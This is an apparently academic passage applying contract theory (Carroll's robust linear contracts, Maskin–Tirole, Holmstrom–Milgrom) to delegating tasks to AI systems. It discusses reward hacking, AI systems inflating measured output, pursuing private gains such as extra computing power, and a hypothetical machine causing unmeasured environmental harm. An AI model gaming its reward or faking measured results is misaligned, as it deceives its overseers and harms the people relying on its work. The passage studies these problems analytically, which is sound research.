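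Concepts of this kind can let parties contract on a property they are unaware of. In one of Halpern and Piermont's examples, a machine may have two properties P and Q, only P, or neither. The buyer wants it only if it has Q, but neither she nor the seller is aware of Q, so they cannot write it into the contract. They can, however, use the phrase "quantum computer", which stands for "P and Q" in the situations where the machine has P and for something else in the situation where it has neither. A contract under which she buys the machine if it has P and is a quantum computer therefore gives her the machine exactly when it has Q. Halpern and Piermont prove more generally that if the parties are aware of the same things, and value objects only for properties and concepts they are aware of, they can write an efficient contract that both will accept.

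A principal who may not be able to list the ways of faking a success can also use this method, by making payment conditional on "original work", which covers tricks she has never heard of. The method is weaker for her than for the buyer, however. Halpern and Piermont's contracts allocate objects according to which sentences are true, so someone must be able to check them. A principal who cannot see the agent's action can enforce "original work" only if the output shows whether the work was original.

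### What an action is and what it brings about

The principal may be able to describe an action, know its payoffs, or both. She can describe an action without knowing its payoffs when, for example, she knows that the agent can submit old work but not how often it would pass. She may also know an action's payoffs without having a description of it. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a commuter choosing a route to work. He thinks of hardly any of the things that could delay him, such as roadworks and ambulances, but if he has a good estimate of how long each route takes, he chooses as well as if he had thought of them all.

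The pair (F, c) that represents an action describes only its payoffs. A principal who has never thought of old work can still consider that the agent might have a free action that succeeds one time in twenty. To that extent, she can reason about actions she could not name, but she has to know which outputs matter. The designers of the machine that repairs the oceans could consider every possible effect on acidity without considering the loss of oxygen.

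Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, made the strongest case that knowing the payoffs is enough. Other economists had attributed the vagueness of contracts to the difficulty of describing, or even foreseeing, what might happen, yet they assumed that the parties could forecast how much a contract would be worth to them. Maskin and Tirole argued that parties who can do this can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

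In their simple illustration, a seller is to deliver one unit of a good. The right good will be worth v to the buyer and any other good will be worth nothing, but nobody can yet describe the right one. Under the contract, the seller describes a good when the time comes, and the buyer either takes it and pays v or refuses it and pays nothing. The seller earns money only by offering the right good, and the two can use an advance payment to divide the gain however they like.

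In the general case, the parties number the possible future actions instead of describing them. They agree in advance which number they want for each pattern of payoffs that might arise, and match the numbers to real actions once the situation is clear. Either party might then lie about the match or about what the actions are worth to him, so the contract lets each challenge the other. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) works through such a challenge, illustrated here with invented numbers. If the price rises with the value the buyer reports, a buyer who values the good at 80 might report 60. The seller can challenge him by offering a choice between buying the good at 70 and not trading. A buyer who valued the good at 60 would refuse, but this buyer accepts because he gains 10. His acceptance proves that he lied, and he has to pay a fine. A seller whose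 challenge fails has to pay twice as much. If the fines are large enough, both sides do best by telling the truth.

The result, which economists call the irrelevance theorem, is that the parties do as well as if they could have described everything in advance. It depends on several conditions:

- Both parties assign the same probabilities to their possible payoffs.
- Both learn what the situation is before they choose the final action, and a court can check whether a given action is feasible.
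- They can commit themselves not to renegotiate. (If they dislike risk, the theorem can survive without this.)
- The contract is "welfare-neutral": it gives the parties the same utilities in any two situations that differ only in ways that do not affect their preferences.

Maskin and Tirole point out that welfare-neutrality fails in the standard principal-agent model. In their example, an agent's widgets come out blue if he works and red if he shirks. Nobody cares about the colour, but it is perfect evidence of effort. If the parties can foresee it, the principal pays only for blue widgets, and a risk-averse agent bears no risk. If they cannot, she has to pay more for better widgets, and he bears the risk that they turn out badly despite his effort. Asking the parties about the colour afterwards does not help, because it no longer affects what either of them wants, so the contract cannot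 separate truth from lies. The parties therefore have to be able to describe signals of performance in advance. For example, a principal can use the date on a file to recognise old work only if she thought of doing so before signing.

The timing in Maskin and Tirole's model also doesn't fit most delegation, because the parties choose the final action after both know the options. The machine that repairs the oceans acts first, and its designers learn about the catalyst from the result. The theorem would fit their problem better if the machine had to propose each method and wait for approval, but the designers would then have to understand each proposal.

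The main objection to assuming that parties can foresee payoffs is that they can hardly do so for events they cannot imagine. Dekel and colleagues call the assumption inappropriate for unforeseen contingencies, though they doubt that dropping it would have interesting consequences. Kochov (2010), in *A Model of Limited Foresight*, proves that a class of models in which people value a plan by working back from its consequences implies perfect foresight and so cannot accommodate unforeseen events. Maskin himself grants that it "may well be too much to expect" people to make such forecasts in reality.

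The objection limits where the theorem can be applied but does not refute it, because the theorem is conditional. Maskin and Tirole wanted to show that economists cannot explain vague contracts by unforeseen events while assuming that people are rational enough to forecast their payoffs, and they called for a weaker form of rationality. The commuter can estimate his journey time without knowing the causes of delay because he has made the journey many times, and an insurer can estimate losses from unidentified causes for the same reason. When an unlisted action would be the first of its type, the principal has no such experience and therefore no basis for a forecast.

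### A surgeon, a fund manager, a coding assistant and the oceans

A hospital that employs a surgeon has known odds. Surgeons mostly perform operations that others have performed and written up, so the hospital's medical staff can describe nearly everything a surgeon might do, including bad options such as operating needlessly or rushing. They are less sure which techniques he has mastered and how careful he is when nobody is watching, but records of past operations give rough probabilities. He may improvise in an emergency in ways that nobody would have listed, but this is a small part of his work. The patient knows far less and would have a known gap if she had to write the contract alone.

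An investor who hires a fund manager knows that her own knowledge is incomplete, since she hires him partly because he knows of assets and strategies that she does not. In *Iterated Revelation*, Piermont (2024) models an investor and a broker in this position and remarks that reasoning perfectly about what one is unaware of seems logically impossible. The investor in his example has never thought about exchange rates. She knows only that three assets are worth 2, 3 and 1 to her on average, and she picks the one worth 3, which is worth 2 to the broker. If the broker told her about exchange rates, she could switch assets according to the rate and raise her payoff to 5, but his would fall to 1, so he keeps quiet. Piermont proposes that she promise to keep her original choice unless the broker agrees to replace it. In this example, the best plan she can then propose gives her 4 and the broker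 3.

A long record of returns gives the investor known odds for ordinary strategies, since she needs only the averages. But the odds remain unknown if the manager might be using a strategy that earns a little in most years and loses a great deal once in thirty, because she can't tell from ten good years whether the manager is using it.

A coding assistant with shell access is an AI system that can give commands to a computer's operating system, so it can read, change, delete or send files and install software. The manuals document every command, but the assistant can also write and run new programs, and a list of commands describes very little of what those programs do. So although one could argue that the developer has a known set, she can describe each step but does not know the payoffs of most sequences of steps. If she realises this, she has a known gap. A user of the same assistant who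 believes that it only edits the file in front of him has an unsuspected gap.

The designers of the machine that repairs the oceans have an unsuspected gap, because it hasn't occurred to them that they might have overlooked a method. A designer who has read the story would at least suspect this, so her gap would be a known one. She could then use a concept, as Halpern and Piermont's buyer does, and withhold the reward if the machine causes "serious harm to the environment". That condition would cover the oxygen even if she hadn't thought of it, provided that someone could recognise the harm in time.

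### Testing whether a result is stretched or broken

Whether AI systems "break" the principal-agent model can only be judged for a specific result and a premise that is false in the case at hand, because the model's many results do not all depend on the same premises. The model is stretched if the result still holds without the premise once someone adds a parameter or accepts a weaker bound. It is broken if the result needs the premise and no useful bound remains without it. A bound is useful if it guarantees the principal more than she would get by not delegating.

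A payment of 50 for a success leaves the principal 75 on average when she knows that working costs the agent 25. If the cost may be higher by as much as e, she can pay 50 + 2e instead. The agent still works, and she keeps 75 − e on average, or 74 when e is 1. The result therefore extends to approximate knowledge of the cost, with e as an added parameter.

The same result fails if the agent has an unlisted free action. At a payment of 50, the agent takes that action however rarely it succeeds, so the payment guarantees the principal only the zero she would get without an agent. Carroll's theorem shows that this is not true of every contract she could offer.

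The irrelevance theorem survives renegotiation under some assumptions and fails under others. If the parties can renegotiate, fines stop working, because the parties would rather split a fine than pay it to an outsider, and a liar who gets part of the fine has less reason to be honest. Maskin solves this for risk-averse parties by making the fine random. A party whose challenge fails either pays the other a large sum or receives the same sum from them, with equal probability. The other party gains nothing on average, but the challenger dislikes the risk, so the threat still works and the theorem holds with risk aversion as an added condition. Hart and Moore's *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), a reply to Maskin and Tirole's criticism, models risk-neutral parties who cannot rule out renegotiation and who face a vast number of possible situations. Maskin acknowledges that in this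 model a mechanism leaves the parties no better off than having no contract.

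## Pay that holds up when some actions are unknown

A principal who suspects that her list of the agent's possible actions is incomplete can protect herself with a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output. The agent will then prefer an unlisted action to the work she knows about only if it also produces something for her. Carroll proved that, under his assumptions, no other single contract has a better worst case.

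In Carroll's model, the principal knows a set A₀ of actions available to the agent. The agent's real set A contains A₀ and may contain any other actions, but she has no probabilities for those. Both parties are risk-neutral, and limited liability applies. At least one known action has an expected output greater than its cost, since otherwise hiring the agent might be worth nothing to her. She judges a contract by its guarantee, which is her lowest expected payoff over all possible sets A, and chooses the contract with the highest guarantee.

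Carroll also wanted to explain why many real contracts pay a percentage. Holmström and Milgrom suggested in 1987 that "the great robustness of linear rules" probably explained their popularity. They doubted that anyone could make this point effectively with a traditional model, in which the principal assigns a probability to everything.

### What a fixed share guarantees

Suppose that the contract pays the agent a share α of output, and let (F, c) be the action he picks from his real set A. Write U₀ for the most he could earn, after costs, from the known actions under the same contract. The guarantee follows in four steps:

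1. The agent's expected pay is at least his expected pay minus his cost, because costs are never negative: E_F[αy] ≥ E_F[αy] − c.
2. His expected pay minus his cost is at least U₀. The known actions are still open to him, so extra actions can only leave him better off.
3. The principal keeps 1 − α of output and the agent gets α, so her payoff is always (1 − α)/α times his pay.
4. Her expected payoff is therefore at least (1 − α)/α × U₀.

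In the running example, working costs the agent 25 and yields 200 half the time, for an expected output of 100. If he gets half of output, working earns him 50 − 25 = 25. Any other action he prefers must pay him at least 25, and the principal keeps as much as she pays him, so she can expect at least 25 too. *Robust Incentives for Effort*, Carroll's summary for computer scientists, uses an example in which the known action has an expected output of 90 and a cost of 10, and the agent gets a third of output. Working then earns him 20, and because the principal keeps twice what she pays him, she can expect at least 40.

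Under the half share, the principal cannot count on more than 25. Suppose the agent has a free shortcut that succeeds just over one time in four. It pays him just over 25, so he prefers it to working, and she also keeps just over 25. He would not take a free shortcut that succeeds less often, and she would earn more from one that succeeds more often. The contract doesn't have to deter every shortcut, because any he takes earns her at least 25.

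To find the best share when there is one known action, write the guarantee as

(1 − α)(E[y] − c/α) = E[y] + c − αE[y] − c/α.

The principal wants to minimize the sum of the last two terms. Their product is always c × E[y], so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at α = √(c/E[y]). The guarantee is then (√E[y] − √c)². With an expected output of 100 and a cost of 25, the best share is √(25/100) = 0.5 and the guarantee is (10 − 5)² = 25. Other shares compare as follows.

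| Agent's share | Agent's payoff from working | Principal's payoff if he works | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| 30% | 5 | 70 | 11.7 |
| 40% | 15 | 60 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 35 | 40 | 23.3 |
| 80% | 55 | 20 | 13.8 |

If the principal knows several actions, she bases the contract on the one with the largest √E[y] − √c, which may not be the one that creates the most surplus. Suppose she also knows a quick method with an expected output of 64 and a cost of 4. It creates a surplus of 60, against 75 for the original work, but it guarantees her (8 − 2)² = 36 instead of 25. The best share to offer the agent falls to a quarter. Low-cost methods are useful to a cautious principal because the agent earns a secure payoff from them even at a low share.

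### The price of robustness

The payment of 50 that suited the known list is a quarter of output, and it guaranteed the principal nothing. Under the half share, she earns 50 instead of 75 if the agent works. If her list turns out to be complete, she has given up 25 for a guarantee she did not need.

If the agent can submit old work that passes one time in twenty, the principal is much better off under the half share. The agent would earn 5 from submitting old work and 25 from working, so he works, and the principal keeps 50 instead of 7.5.

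Both contracts are linear, because any contract that pays nothing for failure is linear when the only other possible output is 200. Here, the size of the share protects the principal. The shape of the contract matters only when a third level of output is possible.

### Why no other single contract guarantees more

Suppose that output can also be 100, and that the principal offers a bonus of 80 for any output of 100 or more. If the agent works, he earns an average bonus of 40, which leaves him 15 after costs. He may also have a free action that yields exactly 100 with probability slightly above 3/16. He takes it because his average bonus is then slightly more than 15. The principal keeps 20 from each success, or about 3.75 on average.

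She could instead pay him 40 per cent of output. He would still receive 40 on average for working, but her guarantee would be 22.5. She can replace any contract with a linear one in this way without lowering her guarantee. Carroll credits Lucas Maestri with the following short proof.

Take any contract w with a positive guarantee, and let (F₀, c₀) be the action the agent would choose if he had only the known actions. Replace w with the linear contract that pays him the same on average for that action, so that α = E_F₀[w(y)]/E_F₀[y]. Now let him have any larger set, and suppose that he picks (F, c) from it under the linear contract. There are two possibilities:

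- F has at least as much expected output as F₀. The principal then keeps at least as much as w would have given her if the agent had only the known actions, which is at least as much as w guarantees.
- F has only a fraction λ of the expected output of F₀. Imagine that the agent had instead faced w with a different unlisted action, which costs c, produces the results of F₀ with probability λ and otherwise produces nothing. This diluted action would pay him at least as much under w as (F, c) pays him under the linear contract, so he would take it. The principal would then get no more than she gets from (F, c) under the linear contract, so w cannot guarantee her more than that.

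Apart from some details about ties, this completes the proof. The diluted action also explains why complicated contracts do badly. The principal knows only that the agent will earn at least U₀, so a contract guarantees her only the least she can earn when he earns at least that much.

Carroll's main proof reaches the same conclusion geometrically. The contract is drawn as a curve, with output on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical axis. The average output and average pay from any action lie in the region the curve spans, and the worst case for the principal lies on that region's left edge. A straight line that touches the region there is also a contract. It pays the agent at least as much as the old contract at every output, and it guarantees the principal at least as much. In the bonus example, this line pays 80 per cent of output and raises her guarantee from 3.75 to 13.75. She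 can then raise it to 25 by lowering the share to half. If the line includes a fixed payment, she can drop it because it doesn't affect the agent's choice of action.

Other contracts sometimes match the linear contract's guarantee. In the example, a bonus of 100 paid only for an output of 200 also guarantees 25. Carroll shows that such ties disappear if every known action except idling can produce every level of output.

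Economists had obtained related results before Carroll. As Carroll recounts, Hurwicz and Shapiro found in 1978 that linear contracts had the best worst case in a class of problems with quadratic effort costs. They measured a contract by the ratio of the principal's profit to the largest total surplus the parties could have achieved. In 2013, Sylvain Chassang derived the same lower bound for linear contracts as Carroll, by the same calculation, but he also used a ratio to show that they were optimal. Carroll's theorem uses the principal's profit itself and assumes nothing about the form of costs or output distributions.

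### Why a growing set of actions does not weaken the guarantee

None of the four steps depends on how many actions A contains, so the half share guarantees 25 whether the agent has one unlisted action or a billion. Carroll shows that his theorem is unchanged if the principal expects at most one unlisted action. Carlier and Davidson expect an AI agent's action set to grow. That growth can reduce the principal's actual earnings, from 50 towards 25 in the example, but it does not by itself lower the guarantee. The guarantee can still fail if an unlisted action causes losses, benefits the agent directly or distorts the measure of output.

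The half share still gives a useful bound when the list of actions is incomplete, whereas the payment of 50 does not. Unlisted actions therefore weaken the model as a whole without invalidating it.

Linear contracts are optimal only if the unknown actions the principal considers possible are varied enough, a condition that is easy to meet when she has little idea what the agent might do. If she were sure that any unlisted action closely resembled a known one, the four steps would still hold, but some other contract might guarantee her more.

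She might also try to find out what the agent can do before setting his pay. Carroll shows that this information would be valuable, because for any set A there is a contract that gives her more than her guarantee by at least some fixed margin. But she cannot get the information by letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts. An agent with a harmful unlisted action would pick the contract that paid him most for taking it, and Carroll proves that no menu has a higher guarantee than the best single contract.

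### Choosing the contract by lottery

Carroll left open what principals could achieve by choosing a contract or menu at random. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that if the best single contract pays the agent a positive share, the principal can always raise her guarantee by tossing a coin between that contract and one with a slightly smaller share. The agent sees the result before he acts.

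In the running example, the principal might toss a coin to choose between a share of 50 per cent and one of 45 per cent. The worst unlisted action is a free one, with an expected output of 50 if she offers only the 50 per cent share and about 44.4 if she offers only the 45 per cent share. An agent who has both actions will always choose the more productive one, since it costs him no more. Expected output in the worst case is therefore 50 whichever share the coin selects. The principal keeps either 50 or 55 per cent of it, with equal probability, so her guarantee rises from 25 to 26.25. She also does better if her list is complete, because the agent works at either share and she earns 52.5 on average instead of 50.

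Two groups independently found the best possible lottery in 2024. One of them published it as Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, and the two groups then combined their work in Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*. Every contract in the best lottery is linear. The principal draws the share from a range between zero and a maximum α*, and the chance that it is α or less is ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − α*). If U₀(α) is what the agent can earn from the known actions at a share of α, her guarantee is the largest value of

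U₀(α) / (−ln(1 − α)),

and α* is the share at which this occurs. In the running example, U₀(α) is 100α − 25 for shares above a quarter, α* is about 0.62, and the guarantee is about 38.2.

This is one and a half times what the best single contract guarantees, and the advantage can be far larger. If working cost the agent 81 instead of 25, the best single contract would guarantee 1 and the best lottery about 4.7. Peng and Tang prove that even when the principal knows only one productive action, the ratio of the lottery's guarantee to the single contract's grows without bound as the cost of that action approaches its expected output.

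However, the best lottery does worse than the coin toss if the list is complete. About three times in ten, it gives the agent less than a quarter of output, and an agent who has only the listed actions then idles. The principal's average payoff if the list is complete is 38.2, no more than her guarantee, whereas a fixed half share would earn her 50. A principal who is fairly confident in her list would therefore prefer the half share, or a coin toss between two nearby shares.

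The lottery also works only if the agent's set of actions does not depend on which contract is drawn. Economists often model the worst case as an adversary who chooses the agent's actions to hurt the principal. If he can choose them after the draw, he can tailor them to the contract and randomising gains her nothing, as both Kambhampati and Peng and Tang point out. Kambhampati and colleagues think it is often reasonable to assume that he chooses before the draw, since a draw made just before the agent sees his contract should not affect which agent the principal hired or what technology exists. But an agent who sees his reward and then looks for new ways to earn it may find different actions under different contracts. With such an agent, the principal cannot rely on the lottery's extra guarantee, though each linear contract in the lottery keeps its own guarantee.

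### Learning from earlier agents

A principal who delegates repeatedly can add to her list of known actions. In *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (Liu 2022), the principal hires a new agent each period and sees which action the agent takes, including its cost and its distribution of outputs. She cannot write the action into a contract, but she can use what she has learned to set the next agent's share. Liu admits that letting the principal see this much is a strong assumption, and suggests thinking of each period as a long stretch in which the agent repeats the same action.

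What she learns depends on how the agents' action sets are related. If they are unrelated, she learns nothing useful and offers Carroll's contract every time. Liu concentrates on two other cases. In the first, the set can only grow, so an action that one agent used remains available to all later ones. In the second, all the agents have the same set.

When the set can only grow, a linear contract is optimal in every period, whatever has happened before. The principal also gains from discovering actions she didn't know about. Suppose she offers the first agent a half share and he uses a free shortcut with an expected output just above 50, the worst case in a single period. She earns only about 25 from him, but she now knows of an action that costs nothing, so she can count on about 50 from the next agent while paying him almost nothing. An unexpected action that helps her less later must also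 hurt her less now. If she weights the two periods equally and offers the first agent half, her total guarantee under Liu's formula is about 60, compared with 50 if she learned nothing.

With two periods and one known productive action, the principal should offer the first agent more than Carroll's share. A higher share makes the known action worth more to the agent, so he will abandon it only for something better, and the principal is then more likely to learn of a valuable action. The effect is strongest when the two periods matter equally. It fades if the second period matters much more, because in the worst case the first agent teaches the principal nothing valuable.

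When all the agents have the same action set, the principal also learns from their choices which actions are not in it. If the first agent chose a shortcut, no available action would have paid him more under his contract. The principal can therefore offer the same contract again and be sure of at least the same expected payoff. This option is worth more to her if she kept a large part of output the first time, so her first contract gives the agent less than Carroll's share. Linear contracts remain optimal if she has used only linear contracts before. After using a nonlinear contract, she may do best to repeat or adjust it, since she already knows how agents respond to it.

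An agent whose abilities are improving fits the growing set better. If nobody has used an action yet, the principal cannot infer that such an agent is unable to take it, and an old contract may produce new behaviour. She still benefits from knowing which actions have worked, provided she survives the surprises that reveal them.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

One objection is that the principal gives up a lot to protect herself against an agent who may not exist. The worst case against the half share is an agent who can produce a quarter of all possible successes for free, and few people can do that. A principal with even a rough idea of the odds might prefer to use them. Suppose she thinks the agent either has only the listed actions or also has a free shortcut that almost never succeeds. A quarter share gives her 75 in the first case and almost nothing in the second, while a half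 share gives her 50 in both. Of these two contracts, she should choose the half share only if she thinks the chance of the shortcut is above one in three.

The model can accommodate some of this knowledge. Carroll concedes that it is unrealistic to let the agent produce large amounts of output for free. If the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of expected output, Carroll shows that a linear contract is still optimal, provided that the minimum is a convex function of output. If each unit of expected output must cost the agent at least a tenth of a unit, the amount that the half share guarantees the principal rises from 25 to 31.25.

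He gives a more general answer in his concluding section, where he discusses whether people who write contracts really maximise their worst case. He offers a "fuzzier story" that he thinks may be closer to the truth. People may be unable to write down their decision problem exactly, or to solve it if they could. They may then be content with a contract that is sure to do reasonably well in a range of approximate models. This is similar to Herbert Simon's "satisficing", where decision-makers settle for an option that is good enough. Many contracts offer some guarantee, but by the theorem, linear ones offer the best.

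This is a good defence of paying a share of output, but a weaker one of paying the share that maximises the guarantee. A principal who wants a good enough result has no special reason to choose exactly half. Moving from a 25 to a 30 per cent share costs her 5 if the agent works and adds 11.7 to her guarantee. Moving from 40 to 50 per cent costs her 10 if he works and adds only 2.5. The objection therefore applies mostly to the last increases in the share and very little to the first. She could reasonably stop at 40 per cent, where she keeps 60 if he works and has nine-tenths of the best possible guarantee.

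Many economists assume that the principal knows every action and then restrict her to linear contracts to keep the mathematics simple. Carroll warns that his theorem does not justify this, because the best linear contract when she knows every action generally differs from the one with the best worst-case result when she doesn't. In the running example, the first pays the agent a quarter of output and the second pays half.

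Another difficulty is that the principal in the model has no probabilities for which actions the agent has, yet she knows the distribution of outputs for any given action and agrees with the agent about it. Carroll suggests that the risks of a particular action may depend on familiar physical events, whereas the set of all possible actions is too abstract to reason about probabilistically. The four steps rely on weaker assumptions. They hold for any action the agent takes, even if the principal could not have described its risks, as long as he judges correctly what it will earn him and she has not overestimated what he can earn from the work she knows about.

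## When unknown actions cause losses, benefit the agent directly or distort the measure

Carroll's guarantee allows the agent any number of unlisted actions, provided that none of them can push output below zero, benefit the agent except through his pay, or make the principal's measure of output inaccurate. The machine that repairs the oceans violates the first and third of these conditions, because it does enormous damage that its designers' measure does not count.

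We drop the restrictions one at a time in the running example, where working costs the agent 25 and yields 200 half the time. We derive the figures below from Carroll's inequality between the agent's payoff and the principal's. He gives the general rules for losses and private gains when he discusses his assumptions. His model leaves out free rewards and false measures of output.

### Output that can fall below zero

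An agent who gets half of any positive output, and nothing otherwise, loses no pay by causing damage. Under this half share, the worst unlisted action for the principal was a free shortcut that succeeds just over one time in four. If its failures now cause a loss of L, the agent still takes it, and the principal loses an average of 0.75L from the failures while keeping about 25 from the successes. The half share therefore guarantees her nothing once L passes about 33.

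The principal can do better by paying for output above −L. Carroll points out that setting the lowest output at zero is only a normalisation, and that with a different minimum the best contract pays a share of whatever exceeds it. An agent who causes damage then loses pay he would have earned by producing nothing, but the principal has to pay him even when he produces nothing.

Adding L to every output turns this into Carroll's original problem. On the new scale, working yields 100 + L and still costs 25, so the best guarantee is (√(100 + L) − 5)². Subtracting L again gives

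125 − 10√(100 + L).

This assumes that working is the only action the principal is sure the agent has. Her guarantee is about 15.5 when L is 20, zero when L is 56.25, and about −880 when L is 10,000. In the last case, the best contract pays the agent almost 500 for producing nothing, and she loses about 400 even if he does the work she wanted, so she would do better not to delegate. Linear contracts are still the best available for any L, but they don't guarantee her a positive payoff once L reaches 56.25.

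The problem comes from combining losses with limited liability. If the agent shared half of every loss as well as half of every gain, Carroll's four steps would still hold, and the half share would guarantee 25 whatever L was. But with an L of 10,000, the agent would have to be able to pay 5,000. Walton and Carroll (*A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, 2022) note that if payments could be arbitrarily negative, selling the agent the whole project would always be optimal. They also concede that limited liability may be less natural between firms than in contracts with individuals. A large company that supplies an AI system could accept liability for ordinary losses, but no company could pay for the loss of a quarter of the oxygen in the air.

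### An agent who gains from the action itself

In Carroll's basic model, no action has a negative cost, so the agent never does something because he likes it. But a real employee can gain by stealing, and an AI system might acquire computing power that it values for its own purposes. Let B be the most that an unlisted action can give the agent beyond his pay. He will accept up to B less in pay than he would earn by working, so under the half share the guarantee falls from 25 to 25 − B.

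A larger share protects the principal better because it makes working worth more to the agent. Carroll shows that a model with private benefits is equivalent to the original model with every cost raised by the largest possible benefit, B. In the example, the cost of working rises from 25 to 25 + B, and the best guarantee becomes (10 − √(25 + B))².

| Largest private gain (B) | Best share for the agent | Guarantee |
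|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 11 | 60% | 16 |
| 24 | 70% | 9 |
| 39 | 80% | 4 |
| 56 | 90% | 1 |
| 75 | 100% | 0 |

The guarantee reaches zero when B is 75, the surplus from working (expected output minus cost). More generally, Carroll states that once the possible private benefit is as large as the surplus from every known action, no contract guarantees the principal anything. He warns that his model does not suit situations where the agent might gain a great deal from undesirable actions, such as stealing all the output.

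Possible losses and private gains together reduce the principal's guarantee by more than the sum of their separate effects. With a possible loss of L and a possible private gain of B, the guarantee is 125 + B − 2√((100 + L)(25 + B)). A possible loss of 20 alone leaves her 15.5 and a possible private gain of 20 alone leaves her 10.8, but the two together leave her −2. To guard against private gains, she has to raise the agent's share. Because he receives that share of everything above −L, raising it also means paying him more when he produces nothing.

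### Rewards that cost the designer nothing

In all these calculations the principal pays the agent out of output, so protection is expensive. AI systems may differ from human workers here. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the system's behaviour and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, called a reward, is only a number, and Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) observe in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that such rewards can be unbounded and can be raised without spending money. A designer who uses rewards instead of wages keeps all the output.

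Suppose that the reward is α times output, where α can now be any positive number. Suppose also that the reward can be negative and that the system pursues it in the way a worker pursues pay. Working earns the system 100α − 25. An unlisted action with expected output E[y] earns it at most αE[y] + B, so the system will prefer that action only if αE[y] + B is at least 100α − 25. Expected output is therefore at least

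100 − (25 + B)/α.

A private gain of up to 75 was enough to eliminate the guarantee under wages. With the same possible gain, a reward of 10 per unit of output guarantees the designer 90, and a reward of 100 per unit guarantees 99. A steep enough reward offsets any bounded private gain. The size of the possible loss does not matter either, because the reward falls in step with output. In effect, the system is an agent who has bought the whole project and can pay for any damage.

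The designer needs to know some limit on B, since for any given α a large enough private gain will outweigh the reward. She also needs a wide range of rewards. Suppose output can lie anywhere between −10,000 and 200, and her training program can only assign rewards within a range of 1,000. For the reward to fall in proportion to output all the way to the worst loss, α can be at most about 0.098. The bound is then about −155, even with no private gain.

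### A measure the agent can inflate

A training program cannot reward output that it does not observe. If the measure is coarse, as Bergemann and colleagues point out, some differences that matter to the designer will not affect the reward. Suppose that the measure is accurate when the system works, but that an unlisted action can make measured output exceed real output by up to M on average. That action earns the system at most α(E[y] + M) + B, and the bound becomes

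100 − M − (25 + B)/α.

The table gives the lowest expected output in three cases.

| Reward per unit of measured output (α) | No private gain, accurate measure | B = 75, accurate measure | B = 75, M = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 0 | −40 |
| 10 | 97.5 | 90 | 50 |
| 100 | 99.75 | 99 | 59 |

No value of α brings the last column above 60. A steeper reward makes real and false output more valuable to the system in the same proportion.

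M includes damage that the measure misses as well as results that the system fakes. The machine that repairs the oceans reports the acidity correctly, but if the lost oxygen is worth 10,000 to the designers and does not affect the reward, M is at least 10,000. Free rewards therefore make the size of a loss irrelevant only if the loss affects the reward.

A steeper reward can even lower the bound on expected output when faking is costly. Suppose there is no private gain, the system can inflate measured output by up to 60, and each unit of inflation costs it 2. At a reward of 2 per unit, faking gains it nothing, and expected output is at least 87.5. At a reward of 10, faking is profitable and the bound falls to 49.5. In a footnote to *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) describe a similar trade-off, where the best incentives balance the extra work they produce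 against the resources the agent wastes on manipulating the performance measure.

Carroll considers contracts that use several measurements, and the best of these pays a fixed amount plus a weighted sum of output and the other measurements. A designer could include an oxygen reading in that sum if she thought of it. But Carroll assumes that the principal always observes output, so this extension does not cover a principal who sees only an imperfect substitute for it.

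### Tasks that are measured unequally

Holmstrom and Milgrom model an agent who divides his effort among several tasks for a principal who may be unable to observe what she gains from them. Their leading example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of teaching the basic skills that the tests covered. Rewarding one task diverts the agent's attention from the others if they compete for the same effort.

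In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he is careful and helpful. The job is worthless to her without some care. They assume the contractor enjoys working up to a point, so he will put in a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and divide them as she asks. Any bonus for speed makes him spend all his time on speed, because care earns him nothing. The best linear contract is therefore a fixed fee with no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

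By contrast, when rewards are free and the measure is accurate, the designer should make the reward as steep as she can. The fixed fee works because the contractor does useful work without a bonus. An AI system that already tends to follow instructions might do the same. If a system has no such tendency, B and its own costs would determine what it does under a constant reward.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite pay in the fast-food industry as evidence for their theory. Franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. On that theory, a franchisee can be trusted with strong incentives because he also owns the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure and which a company manager with the same incentives would neglect. Ownership makes the agent bear consequences that no contract mentions. It is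 hard to see how a designer could give a trained system an equivalent stake, since she would have to measure those consequences before she could reward them.

The theory assumes that the principal knows which tasks she cannot measure. A school board that worries about creative thinking can weaken the test bonus because it knows what the bonus would displace. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her rating. Cheating is a different problem from neglecting an unmeasured task, and a board that had considered only neglect would have had no estimate of how far cheating could raise the scores.

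### Reward hacking

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score at the expense of what its designers wanted. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI alignment and claims only that the application is new.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) suggests why unlisted actions are especially likely to cause it. Designers usually choose a reward that captures their objective within the range of behaviour they imagine. The paper therefore defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true objective on the behaviour of some reference policy, such as typical human driving. A system hacks the reward if it optimises the proxy and does worse on the true objective than the reference policy. The correlation gives little information about actions that the reference policy never takes. In the running example, the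 measure is accurate for working and for idling, and M comes entirely from actions outside the list.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if a change in behaviour that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. It proves that, over the set of all possible policies, only trivial proxies are unhackable, such as a reward that treats every policy alike. Restricting the set to policies that score well does not change this. For finite sets of policies, non-trivial unhackable proxies can exist, and the paper gives the exact conditions. A designer who knows the complete list of actions may therefore be able to find a safe measure that an open-ended set would rule out. The theorem does not bound the harm a hackable proxy allows, so it is compatible with a small M.

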